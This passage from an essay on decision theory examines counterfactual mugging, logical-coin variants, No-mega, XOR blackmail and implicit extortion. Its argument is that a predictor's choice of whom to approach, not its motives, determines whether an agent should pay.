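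A con man can try to get around this by promising more, since he never intends to pay the prize. If he promises $1,000,000, the threshold for h drops from 1% to 0.01%. The reader who worked out the 1% threshold also pointed out that someone posing as Omega has no reason to stop at $10,000. An agent that keeps h fixed as the promised prize grows will pay anyone who names a large enough number, so it has to become more sceptical as the prize rises.

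Other readers also made Omega's demand more extreme. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, but now it asks you to murder 15 people. One person replied that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. Someone else pointed out that the same could be said of meeting Omega at all.

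The results of past games could help an agent judge whether Omega is honest. According to LessWrong's page on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often asks such questions. In such a world, people could compare their results. An honest Omega with a fair coin would give the prize to about half of all payers, so the chance that none of 20 payers would win is about one in a million. An updateless agent can also use this record, by adopting a policy of paying only when past payers have received their prizes.

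The con men described above approach both payers and refusers. A more efficient con man would approach only agents he expected to pay, which would make the losing branch engineered. The agent's calculation would stay the same, even though the scheme would look more like blackmail. A refuser would lose nothing even if asked, so avoiding the request has no value and the probability effect is still zero. The payer's loss comes entirely from handing over $100 for nothing. An agent benefits from keeping predictors away only if they can harm it for refusing.

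LessWrong's page also describes the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a variant that Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it proposed independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead either way, so a predictor gains nothing by loading the coin or waiting to see how it lands. The predictor could still keep the $100 and break its promise, but the agent would find out immediately.

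### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* later replaced the coin with a mathematical fact, whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even (tails) or odd (heads). The digit has only one possible value, but someone who has not calculated it has no reason to favour even over odd.

The case for paying looks much the same as before. If a programmer who can't calculate the digit has to write a program that will face Omega, making the program pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The programmer should take the bet if both outcomes are equally likely.

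However, a predictor that can calculate digits of pi can also choose which one to use. It can check digits until it finds an even one, which takes about two attempts on average, and build the scheme around that digit. The agent may still give the 10,000th digit a 50% chance of being even, but it should be almost certain that whichever digit this predictor chooses is even, because the predictor would never choose an odd one. The 50:50 prior holds for a digit that someone picks without looking. One of Nesov's commenters made the similar point that a distant digit of pi works as a fair coin if both sides agree not to calculate it beforehand.

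The agent may only suspect that the predictor searched for an even digit. Let s be the probability that it did, and suppose that otherwise it picked a digit blindly. The probability of an even digit is then s + (1 − s)/2, or (1 + s)/2. With Nesov's sums, this is below the 0.990 threshold when s is below about 0.980. The prize is so large that even a small chance of a blind pick justifies paying. If the prize were only $150, the agent should refuse once s exceeded 0.2.

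To cheat in this way with a real coin, the predictor would have to keep tossing until it got tails, and a witness could count the tosses. Searching through pi leaves no trace, and an agent that checks the digit will only confirm that the predictor told the truth about it. A better safeguard is to let the agent choose the position, or to use one that nobody would need to search for. Using a round number like 10,000 leaves the predictor few positions to search, though the 10,000th decimal place of pi is an 8, so everyone who plays Nesov's version is in the losing branch.

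Checking the digit also makes prediction harder for an honest Omega. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* considers an agent that verifies the digit before Omega asks for money. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. But an agent that checks an odd digit finds that it is odd, so the comment concludes that what the agent would have done is undefined. This problem doesn't arise if the agent doesn't check, because Omega can then lie about the digit and see what the agent would do. One could also suppose that the check went wrong, but the agent would then have to doubt its own reasoning.

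The agent's best policy depends on how Omega handles this. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by telling a copy of the agent that the digit is even and letting the copy do its own arithmetic. The agent could then calculate the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd, the copy discovers this and pays, and the agent receives $10,000. If it is even, the agent discovers this and keeps its $100. This policy does better than always paying because the agent never loses the $100. But if Omega predicts what the agent would do after a check that came out even, the same policy earns no prize. With a logical coin, the agent therefore needs to know which imaginary situation the prediction is about, as well as that Omega is accurate.

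### No-mega

A predictor can make paying Omega a bad policy without asking for money. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader whom others call Caspian introduced No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega predicts what you would have done if you had never met it and Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. No-mega offers you no choice, so your existing policy towards Omega determines the payout.

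Another comment puts both predictors in a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game with a fair coin. On average, a payer gains $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser gains $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore better when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. If the two predictors are equally likely, a payer averages $2,475 and a refuser $5,000. A reader who replied got a threshold of 9/29, about 0.310, by using a prize of 10 and a demand of 1.

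No-mega's appearance is as exogenous as the coin toss, since neither depends on the agent's policy. Omega's request is the same as in the original problem. But the agent should refuse if p is high, because in this version a promise to pay Omega loses money in a branch where Omega doesn't exist. To show that paying is right, the agent has to consider every branch in which someone acts on a forecast of its answer, not just heads and tails.

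Yudkowsky replied that he would receive No-mega's money only if it predicted what he would do if he knew about No-mega. A policy can depend on what the agent knows, so an agent can pay Omega when it has never heard of No-mega and refuse when it has. This helps if No-mega predicts what an agent would do if it knew the whole set-up. Caspian's No-mega predicts what you would do if you hadn't met it, but Caspian doesn't specify whether you would have heard of it from someone else.

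### Uncertainty about which predictors exist

The box has p written on it, but an agent outside the thought experiment has to supply its own probabilities. One commenter saw no difficulty, because Omega certainly exists once it is standing in front of you, and No-mega almost certainly doesn't. Another objected that an updateless agent can't reason this way, because seeing Omega is an observation.

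*Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a post about updateless decision theory (UDT), turns this into a dilemma. If the agent may take account of having met Omega, why can't it also take account of the coin having landed tails, and keep its $100? If it may not take account of having met Omega, it has to choose the best policy using the beliefs it held before learning anything about the world. Those beliefs cover every predictor that might exist, and it isn't clear that paying is the best policy under them.

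One reply argues that the post misunderstands what thought experiments are for. On this view, they test particular features of a decision theory, and Omega is defined as trustworthy so that other possibilities don't interfere. If No-mega turned out to matter, the right response would be to change the thought experiment. This is a good defence of using the mugging to compare theories, but it is less help to an agent that has actually met a stranger with a coin. A con man could exploit an agent that considered only the two outcomes of an honest predictor's coin toss.

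Another reply is that the answer does depend on the prior, the agent's starting probabilities, but that a realistic agent pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The reply mentions the universal prior, which halves the weight of a possibility for each extra bit in the computer program needed to describe it. With the original sums, paying is better if Omega is a little over twice as likely as No-mega, so a difference of slightly more than one bit in program length would be enough.

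It is hard to say whether that difference exists. No-mega predicts the response to Omega's request, so its description has to include that request, which suggests that No-mega is more complicated than Omega. But No-mega doesn't need a coin and never collects any money, which shortens its description. The difference required also depends on the amounts. A No-mega that offered $1,000,000 for refusing would have to be about 202 times less likely than Omega, a difference of nearly eight bits. The response in the discussion was that other probabilities matter too, and that we know far too little to say which policy an updateless agent would choose from a given prior.

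The strange predictors might cancel out, but only if their probabilities match very closely. A reader of Nesov's post invented MetaOmega, which pays you $10,000 only if No-mega would have given you nothing. If MetaOmega is as likely as No-mega, the two have no overall effect on the choice, and the agent can consider Omega alone. The match must be close because Omega is also extremely unlikely before the agent has observed anything. If Omega's prior probability is one in a billion, No-mega's probability needs to exceed MetaOmega's by only one in two billion for refusing to be the better policy.

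A different reader worried about a "counter-counterfactual mugging", in which Omega scans your brain, empties your bank account if you have committed to paying in the ordinary mugging, and otherwise gives you $1,000,000. The reader asked how anyone could weigh such games without favouring the ones that people happen to have thought of. Someone replied that, without any evidence for such a being, it belongs with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should make us believe in God. But the same was true of Omega until it appeared, and an updateless agent isn't supposed to change its policy because Omega has appeared.

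An agent's answer to Omega can matter even in worlds where Omega doesn't exist. As a commenter later concedes in Nesov's thread, No-mega can act on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. So even if an agent facing Omega is much more likely to be in a world with Omega alone than in one where No-mega is also watching, it doesn't follow that its answer mostly affects its dealings with Omega. Paying Omega depends on the same kind of influence, because the $10,000 comes from a branch in which Omega never asks for anything. An agent that counts this influence when it favours paying must also count it when it favours refusing.

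The argument resurfaced in the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*. One side holds that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably fail to learn, because its prior would include imaginary gods whose arbitrary commands it would obey. The other side asks why this is a special problem for updateless agents. An agent that updates on evidence might start out convinced that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. If a reasonable prior solves the problem for that agent, the second side asks why it wouldn't also solve it for an updateless one.

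The comparison is fair for gods that leave no evidence, but other gods are a bigger problem for the updateless agent. If a god promised to appear on Tuesday and didn't, an ordinary agent could stop worrying about it. An updateless agent would still give weight to the branch in which the god appeared, if the god there rewards it for what it does in this one. The updateless agent therefore needs a better prior, since it can't count on later evidence to correct the prior's mistakes.

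Open-minded updatelessness is meant to ease this burden by letting the agent revise its prior. According to a comment that describes the original idea, the agent can do so when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks further about how one ought to choose a prior. An agent that had never thought of No-mega could add it on hearing the story and reconsider whether to pay. But a predictor that wanted the agent's $100 would describe Omega in detail and leave No-mega out.

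## A fair coin inside an extortion scheme

A predictor's expected profit equals the payer's expected loss only if refusers get nothing. A predictor that would harm refusers can profit from agents who are right to pay, even with a fair coin. The coin determines how often tails comes up, but the predictor chooses whom to toss it for, and may pick those it predicts would pay. The losing branch is then engineered, even though the coin is fair and the predictor is honest.

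### The same threat with different victims

This invented example uses Nesov's dollar amounts. An accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it destroys $10,000 of the agent's property if it predicts that the agent would have refused after tails, and otherwise does nothing. The predictor explains all of this when it asks for the money.

If the predictor tosses the coin for everyone, an agent that pays loses $100 half the time, or $50 on average, while one that refuses loses $10,000 half the time, or $5,000 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays. It would prefer a world without this predictor, but none of its policies leads to one.

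Now suppose the predictor makes its forecast first and tosses the coin only for agents it expects to pay. Agents that pay still lose $50 on average, while agents that refuse lose nothing because the predictor never approaches them. An updateless agent therefore refuses.

The agent hears the same speech in both versions, and the coin is equally fair, but the agent's chance of being in the game differs. If the predictor plays with everyone, the request for $100 has a probability of one half under either policy. If it plays only with payers, that probability is one half for a payer and zero for a refuser. The coin is exogenous in both versions, but the scheme (the whole arrangement of coin, demand and harm) is exogenous only when the predictor plays with everyone.

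An agent can go wrong if it sets aside the fact that the coin landed tails but still takes for granted that the predictor has picked it. It then compares $50 with $5,000 and pays in both versions. But when the predictor plays only with payers, nobody ever suffers the $5,000 loss, because the predictor tosses the coin only for agents it expects to pay and destroys the property only of agents it expects to refuse, and no agent is in both groups. The predictor loses nothing by making the threat, which works only on agents who treat the scheme as a fixed part of the world.

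CDT and EDT agents keep their $100 in both versions because they have seen tails and the harm occurs only on heads. Refusing protects them from the predictor that seeks out payers, but it costs them $5,000 on average against the one that plays with everyone. They paid in the virus case because the harm was still to come. If we again set aside the possibility that the agent is a simulation, an agent will pay to avoid harm in the other coin branch only if it gives weight to branches it is not in.

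### Gifts and harms

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega offers a gift on heads, while this predictor threatens harm. Either one could play with everyone or only with the people it expects to pay, which gives four cases.

| | Played with everyone | Played only with predicted payers |
|---|---|---|
| **$10,000 gift to payers on heads** | Payer +$4,950, refuser 0: pay | Payer +$4,950, refuser 0: pay |
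| **$10,000 harm to refusers on heads** | Payer −$50, refuser −$5,000: pay | Payer −$50, refuser 0: refuse |

The payoff effect of paying is +$4,950 in all four cells. Within the game, a payer always does $10,000 better than a refuser on heads and $100 worse on tails, whether the $10,000 is a gift or an avoided loss. An agent that considered only the payoff effect would therefore pay in every cell. The probability effect is zero in three cells and −$5,000 in the fourth, where the predictor aims harm at payers.

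When Omega offers its gift only to predicted payers, the losing branch is engineered, because being a payer raises the probability of the request from zero to one half, just as it does in the harmful scheme. But here the agent has no reason to object. A payer gains $4,950 on average, and a refuser loses nothing by being left out, since it would have won nothing anyway. The policy's effect on the probability of the losing branch therefore counts against paying only if it leaves payers worse off than refusers.

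Lending works similarly. A bank lends to people it expects to repay, so a borrower faces a repayment only because the bank predicted they would make it. The repayment is a loss when viewed alone, but the borrower also had the use of the loan. Someone the bank expected to default would have had no loan to repay.

A predictor can also combine a gift with a threat. Let G be the gift to payers on heads, H the harm to refusers on heads, and c the demand on tails. With a fair coin, the better policy is to pay when:

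Played with everyone: G + H > c

Played only with payers: G > c

The harm does not appear in the second condition because a refuser never enters the game. Suppose the predictor offers a gift of $40, threatens harm of $10,000 and demands $100. If it plays only with payers, a payer loses $30 on average, so refusing is better however large the threat is. The threat makes paying look worthwhile to anyone who assumes that the game will take place whether or not they would pay.

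If the predictor makes mistakes, the better policy depends on how many forecasts it makes. Suppose it makes one forecast and uses it both to choose its victims and to decide what to do on heads. A refuser whom it mistakes for a payer then enters the game but suffers no harm, because the predictor uses the same mistaken forecast on heads. Refusing is therefore the better policy however often the predictor errs. If the predictor instead makes a new and accurate forecast on heads, a refuser chosen by mistake can lose $10,000. The threshold for the threat ratio is then 100/10,000, or 1%. A predictor that played with every payer and 2% of refusers would cost a refuser $100 on average, twice what it costs a payer.

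A scheme can also be nearly exogenous for each agent but engineered for all of them together. Suppose the predictor plays with everyone in a town, but visits only if it expects enough payers to make the trip worthwhile. One more refuser will rarely keep it away. If it comes anyway, refusing costs the agent $4,950 on average, and if the refusal keeps it away, the agent saves $50. A single agent should refuse only if its refusal is more than 99 times as likely to prevent the visit as the predictor is to come regardless. But an updateless agent whose neighbours all reason exactly as it does can keep the predictor away by refusing, because everyone else in the town will refuse too.

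### An exogenous loss and an engineered letter

In the harmful schemes so far, the predictor would cause the damage itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, the researcher causes no damage and decides only whether to send the trading program a letter asking for $100 million.

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer** | No letter, loses $150 million | Letter, pays $100 million |
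| **Refuser** | Letter, loses $150 million | No letter, loses nothing |

Almost all of the payer's average loss of $100.2 million comes from paying in the common case, when there is no scandal.

An EDT agent still pays. Once it has the letter, paying is better news than refusing, because it would mean losing $100 million with no scandal instead of losing $150 million. The philosopher David Lewis had accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein designed the problem as an example that could not be explained away by the usual defences of EDT.

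If the same agent had chosen its policy before the letter came, it would have refused, because neither policy is evidence about the scandal at that point and refusing has the smaller average loss. It goes wrong when it treats the letter as settled, much as it treats tails as settled in the mugging.

With a perfect predictor, the 0.4% chance of a scandal doesn't affect the EDT agent's decision. The agent would pay even if the chance were one in a billion, because refusing after receiving the letter would still mean that the scandal was real. The researcher can therefore pick any disaster the agent fears, however unlikely, and charge almost as much as the disaster would cost.

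An EDT agent may refuse to pay a fallible predictor. Suppose the researcher always knows whether there is a scandal but predicts both payers and refusers with only 99% accuracy. Most letters that reach a refuser are then mistakes, because wrong forecasts are more common than scandals. An EDT agent that considers refusing would estimate the chance of a scandal at about 28% and its expected loss at about $43 million, so it refuses to pay the $100 million. With these sums, it pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. Refusing is the better policy at any accuracy, since paying never prevents the scandal. In the virus case, by contrast, paying is the better policy if the forecaster is inaccurate enough.

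### From evidential blackmail to XOR blackmail

The problem is now better known as XOR blackmail. XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, called XOR blackmail a new decision problem. The paper it was announcing was later published in *The Journal of Philosophy* as Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). But Soares and Fallenstein had already described the problem's structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit them.

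Yudkowsky and Soares replace the scandal with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour of an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask her for $1,000, but sends the letter only in one of two cases: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. With these sums, the extortion works with a much less accurate predictor. If the chance of termites were also 0.4%, an EDT agent would pay a predictor that was right only about 53% of the time, because it will pay $1,000 if paying is evidence that the chance of a $1,000,000 loss is just 0.1 percentage points lower.

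In the smoking lesion, an older problem of this kind, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. EDT seems to advise against smoking, since smoking is evidence of the lesion. Defenders of EDT answered with the "tickle defence", that an agent who notices her own craving already has this evidence, so she learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help with the letter, because paying and refusing are still correlated with different facts about the termites, however well the homeowner knows her own desires. If she is almost certain that she will pay, she still regards refusing as evidence of termites, and so she pays. She escapes only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because she then has no way to evaluate it.

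CDT and functional decision theory both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose a homeowner has termites, gets the letter and refuses. According to CDT, if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still be there, which means that a perfect predictor would have been wrong. According to functional decision theory, the termites would still be there but the letter would never have come. Only functional decision theory takes into account that the letter is engineered. CDT can refuse without doing so because the loss is exogenous, so its refusal here doesn't show that it would also resist the virus.

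Whether any of this is blackmail is debatable. The problem is now called the *Termite Dilemma* on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky objects to the older name because the scheme isn't blackmail in the usual sense. In his version, the predictor states in the letter that it didn't put the termites there. He also points out that a refuser gets the letter only when the infestation is real, so for her it is a free warning. If she can use it to limit the damage, she is better off than if the predictor had never taken an interest in her, which is never true of a victim of the virus.

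*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) makes the case against EDT without a blackmailer, using a fair coin and a coloured light. Captors toss the coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, the light indicates the result with 90% accuracy, with red suggesting tails. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red, whatever the coin showed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice.

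If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light in front of him may be one that he has already rigged, so it is weaker evidence and his estimate falls to between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent in John's place pays to lower this estimate, although the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the same charge, but they prefer their own case because it needs no exotic predictor and the agent tampers directly with the signal. Unlike XOR blackmail, however, their case depends on how someone who may have forgotten an earlier round should assign probabilities, and they acknowledge that the argument fails on one of the competing views.

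### Whether it helps to be expected to pay

An agent may not be able to tell from its own experience which kind of scheme it is in. Paul Christiano's *Implicit Extortion* describes a manipulator that, without ever announcing a threat, does something harmful whenever the target fails to do what it wants, until the target learns to comply. Christiano is mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever has brought it reward, but he thinks people and organisations are vulnerable too.

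In his example, the manipulator asks for $100 at a time and can spend $500 to cause the target $150 of trouble. A target that has learned to pay, but refuses one request in ten as an experiment, pays $900 over ten requests. The manipulator spends $500 on the one punishment and keeps $400. Each payment looks sensible to the target because it costs $100 and avoids $150 of trouble. But the manipulator would lose $500 on every request to a target that always refused.

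The manipulator can even start with gifts. It might send back $20 whenever the learner sends $10, reduce the reward once the habit has formed, and gradually add punishments for not paying. The learner can't distinguish the rewards from the punishments, because the advantage of paying over not paying can stay the same throughout. Paying also has the same effect on the payoff whether it earns Omega's gift or prevents the destruction of property.

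In the comments on the post, one reader asked how to tell extortion from other forms of trade. Someone suggested checking whether you are worse off when other people expect you to pay, as with extortionists, or better off, as with trading partners. Another participant objected that people only ever pay when they expect to do better by paying, and asked how to classify "pay me $5 or I won't give you this hamburger" and "pay me $60 or I'll put a lock on your storage unit". *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because both sides can gain from a payment once there is a threat.

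The test distinguishes these examples by what happens before anyone makes a demand. A hamburger stand that expects you to buy has a reason to open near you, which is good for you if you like hamburgers. Someone who expects you to pay $60 has a reason to lock your storage unit. In both cases you may prefer paying to not paying once the demand arrives, but you would want a reputation for refusing only in the second.

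The test gives the right answer in all four cells of the table, provided that it compares an agent whom others correctly expect to pay with one whom they correctly expect to refuse. Being a known payer is worth $4,950 in both of Omega's games and in the harmful game played with everyone, but it costs $50 when the predictor aims the harm at payers. The test also implies that the trading program should refuse the researcher's letter, because a reputation for paying would cost it $99.6 million on average.

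It works less well as a definition of extortion, and the reply included the caveat that there might be better ones. If Omega's coin lands tails 99.9% of the time, being a known payer costs $89.90 on average, but that makes it a bad bet rather than extortion. A predictor that destroys the property of every refuser it finds is extorting money in any ordinary sense, even though its victims do better if it expects them to pay.

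To apply the test, an agent has to know what happens to refusers. Christiano points out that an updateless agent resists extortion because it sees that giving in makes it a target. He adds that it can't use this link if it mistakes the manipulator's punishments for a fact about its environment. Other agents' losses provide some evidence. If the predictor plays with everyone, about half of all refusers lose $10,000. If it plays only with payers, only payers have lost money.

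## Whether the predictor's motives matter

An agent often can't see what happens to refusers, but it may know something about what the predictor wants. Omega has no apparent use for $100, while a blackmailer wants money. This difference may seem to justify paying Omega, who doesn't care how the agent fares, and refusing the blackmailer, who wants something from the agent.

This explanation conflates two kinds of indifference. A predictor is disinterested if it has no preference about the agent's money or welfare. The losing branch is exogenous if the predictor doesn't adjust that branch's probability to the agent's policy. Only exogeneity matters when calculating what a policy is worth. Omega gives the prize only to agents who would pay, but the losing branch is still exogenous because a coin flip determines whom Omega asks for money.

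Comparing threats with rain helps separate the two kinds of indifference. In the discussion of Christiano's post on implicit extortion, one participant argued that carrying an umbrella is the same decision as paying someone who would otherwise hurt you, because in both cases you accept a small loss after learning that a larger one follows if you don't. The reply was that people make threats because they expect them to change your behaviour, whereas rain is just as likely whether or not you would carry an umbrella.

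Rain has no motives, and it falls on people whether or not they carry umbrellas, so the comparison doesn't yet show which of these facts matters. We can change one at a time to find out. Suppose a cloud-seeding machine that nobody controls makes rain only over people who would carry umbrellas. You would do better to be someone who leaves the umbrella at home, even though the machine has no motives. Now suppose a spiteful god makes it rain on everyone equally often because it enjoys the sight. An umbrella is then as useful as it is in ordinary rain, even though the god is malicious.

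### The case for trusting a disinterested predictor

The best argument for caring about motives is that a predictor who wants neither the agent's money nor its ruin has no ordinary reason to build a losing branch. The researcher in the virus case risked a crash only to get the agent's money. If a predictor with nothing to gain asks for $100, most likely something else, such as a coin, put the agent in that position.

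A predictor that wants money also has a reason to select people by their policies. A thief prefers victims who hand over their wallets, and learns to avoid the rest. A disinterested predictor has no such preference, so there is less reason to suspect that it chose the agent for being a payer.

These are good reasons to think that a disinterested predictor's losing branch is probably exogenous, but they don't guarantee it. A being with no stake in the outcome also has no obvious reason to toss a coin, collect $100 or give away $10,000, yet Omega does all of this. Whatever explains Omega's behaviour, whether programming, habit or curiosity, could also explain a practice of harming people who would pay. Once the agent knows the predictor's rule, learning that the predictor is disinterested doesn't change the calculation.

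### When motives point the wrong way

In a hypothetical case, an abandoned machine scans everyone who walks past. If the scan shows that a person would pay $100 to stop a countdown to the destruction of $10,000 of their property, the machine starts that countdown. It does nothing to anyone else. Only inserting $100 stops the countdown, and the money drops into a furnace.

Nobody profits from this arrangement, and the machine has no goals. But the agent should still refuse, because a payer loses $100 on each walk and a refuser loses nothing. If a fault made the machine start a countdown for everyone, the agent should pay, because a refuser would lose $10,000 and a payer would still lose only $100. The fault doesn't give the machine a motive, so motives can't explain why the answer changes.

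Bomb, a thought experiment that *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes from a critique of the theory, is a deadlier case of this kind. The agent chooses between two boxes: Left, which is free, and Right, which is safe but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice and put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right. Whatever motives the predictor had when she was alive, she can't now be hoping to collect the $100.

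*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a variant called Bomb*, in which the boxes are transparent and the predictor is Omega. Omega predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and would have kept the box empty for an agent that would take Left anyway. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict its actions again, so it has no reputation to protect by taking Left.

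Functional decision theory still recommends Left, even when the agent can see the bomb. Agents with this policy almost never see a bomb, because Omega is so rarely wrong. The recommendation depends on Omega's rule and accuracy, and the problem gives no reason why Omega would follow that rule.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* then considers plain blackmail, in which Omega demands $100 to keep an embarrassing fact private. The Omega that plants bombs doesn't ask for money, but if this one threatens only people it expects to pay, the agent has the same reason to refuse as in Bomb*.

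A predictor may be worth paying even if he is greedy and hostile. Suppose a rich woman's will orders her executor to play Omega's game once with each of her heirs. The executor predicts people very well, despises the heirs and inherits whatever they don't win. But a court supervises the coin and makes him file each forecast before the toss, so he can't change it after seeing heads. The court also dismisses him if heirs who see tails prove his forecasts wrong. An heir who would pay gains $4,950 on average.

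The executor would never have offered this game freely, because money passes only between him and the heir, so the heir's expected gain is his expected loss. Before the toss, he hopes that every heir is a refuser, so an heir who refuses out of dislike is doing him a favour. He wants an heir to pay only once the coin has landed tails. Because what he wants changes after the toss, the heir can't decide whether to pay by following the rule "Never give a hostile predictor what it wants".

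Good intentions aren't a reliable guide either. In one story from the online debate, an altruist called Predictor Gamma helps every CDT agent for free. But Gamma thinks it may be able to extort money from agents that follow functional decision theory, so it asks them for payment and lets them die if they won't commit to paying. These agents would be better off if Gamma mistook them for CDT agents.

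Gamma also complicates the idea of an engineered branch because it responds to which theory an agent follows as well as whether the agent would pay. A CDT agent that would never pay gets free help, while an agent that follows functional decision theory and refuses to pay gets none. The latter could escape the researcher's virus by becoming a refuser, but that alone wouldn't let it escape Gamma's demand.

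### Predictors as players

One could bring motives back in by treating every predictor as a player with its own preferences. In a LessWrong comment, Macé interprets problems with a perfect predictor as games in which the agent moves first and the predictor sees the move and makes its best reply. Economists call these players a Stackelberg leader and follower. The agent's move is its policy, which the predictor forecasts instead of observing.

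The essay that recast Bomb as a ransomware attack also treats predictors of hypothetical choices as players. It contrasts them with the predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem, who forecasts the choice the agent will actually make and changes nothing the agent can see before choosing.

We can always find preferences that fit a predictor's rule. The simplest way is to give the predictor one point whenever it follows the rule and nothing otherwise. The abandoned machine then becomes a player that likes starting countdowns for payers, and Omega becomes one that likes rewarding them, but both act exactly as before.

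The predictor has a more believable motive in the ransomware case. In the original Bomb problem, the predictor leaves a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she wrote the note before running her simulation, its wording couldn't depend on the result, and the agent would learn nothing about the bomb from it. To write an informative note, she must first work out what the agent would do after reading it. She then leaves both the note and the bomb for an agent that would take Right, and neither for one that would take Left.

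The extortionist in the ransomware case follows the same procedure, with paying the ransom in place of taking Right and refusing in place of taking Left. In the essay, a refused attack costs the extortionist money, which is a reason to leave refusers alone. Suppose attacking a payer earns $100, attacking a refuser loses $20, and leaving a company alone earns nothing. The extortionist then does best by attacking only payers.

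The size of the cost matters when forecasts are uncertain. If the chance that a company pays is p, attacking is profitable when:

100 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

The extortionist therefore attacks any company with more than a one in six chance of paying. If a refused attack cost the extortionist $900, they would attack only when the chance of payment was above 90%. An extortionist with little to lose will attack even when payment is unlikely, and so will attack more companies that refuse. This raises the threat ratio and weakens the case for refusing.

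If even a machine without goals can count as a player, there may seem to be no difference between an opponent and a coin. Game theorists treat chance as a kind of player, called Nature, which has no preferences and makes each move with a fixed probability. One could even assign the coin preferences, for example by modeling it as indifferent between heads and tails.

Unlike the extortionist, the coin behaves the same way towards agents who pay and agents who refuse. Describing both as players with preferences can't remove this difference, because the invented preferences have to reproduce what each of them does. The value of a policy depends on the probability of each branch and the agent's payoff in it. The invented preferences change neither, so the agent should make the same choice as before.

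Knowing an extortionist's motives would help a company predict how the extortionist's rule for choosing targets might change. Greed and a dislike of payers could both lead someone to attack only companies that would pay, and a company should refuse both kinds of extortionist while they follow that rule. But if the police began seizing every ransom, a greedy extortionist would stop, while one who disliked payers would carry on.

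The same essay proposes a decision procedure with an exception for extortion, but the exception can backfire. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for other processes that compute the same decision, such as a predictor's simulation of it, and departs from CDT if it would gain by treating its own choice as determining theirs. But if other agents try to use this connection to extort something from it, the agent ignores the connection and returns to CDT.

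Making an exception for extortionists by following CDT works against a letter about termites, because CDT refuses to pay. It fails against ransomware because, as the essay acknowledges, a CDT agent typically pays the extortionist. Taken literally, the exception would turn a refuser into a payer as soon as it recognised that it was dealing with an extortionist. The agent would do better without the exception, since it could see that a policy of refusing keeps the extortionist away.

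### Muggings among self-interested players

If exogeneity is what matters, a counterfactual mugging should be possible even when everyone is self-interested. A comment on the Alignment Forum describes one, in reply to a post about muggings that use a digit of pi. The post's objection was that Omega must deceive a copy of the agent to find out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Omega would have to falsify the copy's arithmetic and, because calculations are connected, more and more of the rest of mathematics.

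The post also describes such a game as unfair. Two agents that behave identically in reality could receive different rewards because only one of them works out the digit by a method that Omega fails to tamper with, so only that agent's copy would notice the deception.

The version in the comment needs no deception. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about whether the ten-billionth digit of pi is odd or even. Later, everyone can calculate it. During the first period, Omega sets p to its estimate of the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega later tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p, and gives the agent $10 on heads. If the digit is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

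Omega doesn't have to put anyone in a false world, because it makes its estimate before it knows the digit. If it recognises a payer with certainty, p is 1, and the payer gains $4.50 on average at the original even odds. For a refuser, p is 0 and the gain is nothing. Even if Omega's estimates are rough, paying is the better policy as long as it raises p by more than 0.1.

The comment adds that Omega may be a CDT agent, provided that its preferences make this value of p the best one for it to choose. For example, suppose a sponsor funds the prizes and fines Omega for inaccurate estimates whenever the digit is odd. The fine is (1 − p)² dollars if the agent pays and p² dollars if it refuses. If Omega thinks the chance of payment is a, then:

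Expected fine = a × (1 − p)² + (1 − a) × p²

This is lowest when p equals a, so an Omega that cares only about its own money will set p honestly. It would also like to receive the agent's $1, but misstating p can't make the agent more likely to pay if the agent doesn't see p.

A greedy Omega also can't search through pi for a digit that suits it, because it can't calculate the digit. When Omega sets up the game, neither it nor the agent knows the digit's parity. The agent can therefore rely on the limit on Omega's computing power, where it might otherwise have relied on Omega's lack of interest in money.

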